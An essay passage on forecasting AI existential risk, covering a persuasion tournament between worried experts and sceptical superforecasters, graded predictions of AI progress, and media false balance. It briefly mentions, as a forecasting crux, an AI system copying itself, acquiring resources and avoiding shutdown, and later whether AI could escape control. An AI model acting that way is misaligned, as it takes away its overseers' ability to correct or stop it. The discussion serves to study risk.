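In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers made forecasts, read one another's arguments and revised their estimates. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Individual estimates of that risk varied much more,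 with the middle 90 per cent of participants, excluding a few who said zero, ranging from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive exercise, which Rosenberg (2025) describes in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. In April and May 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another, online and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that paid for the project. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

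They forecast the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A world in which AI ruled a large and prosperous population would not count.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group's median | 25% | 20% |
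| Midpoint | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The worried group's median fell by five points, but the sceptics had not necessarily persuaded them. Of the six worried participants who lowered their figures, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. At the end, the worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics' median.

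Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and his co-workers next looked for a *crux*, a question that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. So even if both sides respond honestly to the evidence of the next few years, most of their disagreement will probably remain. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own colleagues would change their minds.

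The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust than the sceptics did in theoretical arguments with several steps.

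The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harm, including big falls in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40, so the midpoint, 35 per cent, was only 5 points from either. Many sceptics also thought their own low forecasts were worryingly high. One participant thought a 1 per cent chance of mass death and a 25 per cent chance called for the same policy, because both were "too damn high".

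This exercise comes closer than most public debates to satisfying the conditions for averaging. The participants had little to gain by exaggerating to one another, and they had shared their evidence for weeks. If they differed only in how they read the same evidence, the listener has a reason to use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7 per cent. But they also held rival views of how the world works. A listener who thinks one of those views is right, but has no idea which, should be near 10 per cent. The two answers differ by a factor of six, and the listener cannot tell from either group's figures which situation applies. The result also depends on the decision to recruit eleven people from each side, which does not reflect how common each opinion is.

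### Who was right about the pace of progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts were also too slow, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too fast. Todd writes that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. The company leaders, who had the most commercial interest, were therefore closer to the truth than the disinterested forecasters.

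The tournament's follow-up in September 2025 gives similar evidence. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved on several benchmarks. Experts had given 24.6 per cent, so both groups were surprised.

For some questions, the truth lay outside the range of most forecasts. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people forecast less, but the real figure reached 94 per cent by September. Averaging his forecast with a lower one would have moved it further from the truth.

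Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In December 2024, AI researchers' median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, in about 2054. Almost a year later, the median expert forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

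Revenue also exceeded forecasts that seemed extreme at the time. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's explanation of his errors shows how splitting the difference can fail. In early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would continue the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. Forecasting the midpoint may have been a sensible hedge, but if AI was going to follow one trend or the other, the midpoint was certain to be wrong.

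He also had a problem with scales. Progress on these benchmarks tends to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Someone who saw the first rise and expected the same two-point gain from 10 per cent would have predicted 12 instead of 20.

The fastest forecast was sometimes too fast, however. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. They were grading their own work, but Todd's range of 70 to 90 per cent is even more favourable to them. The true overall pace therefore lay between *AI 2027* and the cautious majority, and averaging the scenario with a forecast of half its speed would have been about right. The revenue forecasts for the same year, some of them by the same forecasters, did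 not bracket the truth.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record. Of the five famous predictions that had reached their deadlines, only one had come true. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but it hadn't made radiologists obsolete, written 90 per cent of code or become smarter than any human by the predicted dates. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, which are more likely to be exaggerated, whereas the surveys that Todd used asked everyone on a panel the same questions. The four failed predictions are therefore weak evidence about typical forecasters.

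Two of the failed predictions, about radiologists and about AI agents joining the workforce, concern AI's effects on the economy as well as its capabilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected little effect on growth and employment so far, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that society will absorb AI slowly. The optimists about capability and the sceptics about effects could both be right. A listener who reduced each side's opinion to one overall speed for AI and took the middle would have been wrong about both capability and effects.

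### Why a record on pace doesn't settle the risk

Superforecasters were wrong about the pace of AI progress, so a listener should put less trust in their low estimates of extinction risk. The error alone doesn't make those estimates worthless, and how much it should reduce trust depends on how closely the risk follows the pace of progress.

The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. A listener who accepted these estimates and thought the two futures equally likely would start at 6 per cent, and should move to 10 on learning that progress would be rapid. That is a large increase, but it is still well below Irving's 50 per cent. The optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because people have less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether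 a smaller disaster would first frighten governments into acting.

Risk also depends on questions that can't be settled with a benchmark, such as whether AI systems will pursue dangerous goals and whether people can stop them if they do. Some of the company leaders who predicted the pace well think AI may be catastrophic, but LeCun could be wrong about speed and still right about control. The researchers behind the adversarial collaboration left open how far we should trust one side's forecast for 2100 if that side proves right about what AI is like in 2030.

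AI itself may become the disinterested third source that the listener lacks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But researchers don't yet know how well that success carries over to less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won. Whether AI will escape control is one of these less ordinary questions, and a listener might reasonably wonder whether an AI system is disinterested when answering it.

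Smaller harms will give the listener better evidence sooner. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts said 62 per cent, superforecasters 70 and the public 35. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction in the earlier tournament, but they were more worried about this. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event would happen by 2031, so the listener can begin checking their forecasts in a few years.

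### Charges of false balance

Critics of the coverage agree that it distorts the debate but disagree about which view gets too much attention. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* reviews a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026. The directors interviewed people who predict extinction, researchers on AI ethics, enthusiasts, and the heads of three leading companies. The reviewer, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, says it isn't balance to put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky. She also complains that the film leaves out some speakers' more extreme proposals, such as Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

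Her most interesting objection is that the film presents Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, and gradually adopts his view as its own. But his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, partly for work on that community's messaging. If she is right, viewers who distrusted both extremes and settled on Harris would have chosen someone with a stake in one of them. She is also an advocate, with a newsletter called *AI Panic*, but viewers can check the grant without trusting her.

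Another reviewer she quotes thought the film gave both the pessimists and the enthusiasts so much time, with so little challenge, that its first half resembled a long advertisement for AI. The two sides disagree about whether AI will save or destroy us, but they agree that it will be immensely powerful. A film can therefore balance the two sides and still be lopsided on how powerful AI will be.

The opposite complaint is that the media and politicians don't take the danger seriously enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that experts' estimates deserve attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts that there is broad consensus that misaligned AI is a significant threat. On that view, inviting someone to dismiss the danger is itself false balance. In *The left is missing out on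 AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) makes the related charge that the political left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore.

The researchers' answers support part of each complaint. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so people who warn about it are not a fringe. But the median was 5 per cent, so someone who is nearly certain of extinction doesn't represent the field. A programme with Yudkowsky and LeCun would leave viewers with an estimate near 50 per cent and make researchers look more polarised than they are. To convey the weight of opinion, a reporter could give the survey figures and add that researchers broadly agree that work to reduce the risks should have higher priority.

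Even a fair panel's result depends on who attends. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes a conference in Berkeley where many people expected human-level AI soon, while those who think AI is practically useless were less well represented. At a conference of humanities scholars, the balance might be reversed.

Excluding a view because few experts hold it is also risky here. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming success in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A producer who had consulted the researchers' median forecast of 2054 would have had good reason to leave Schmidt out.
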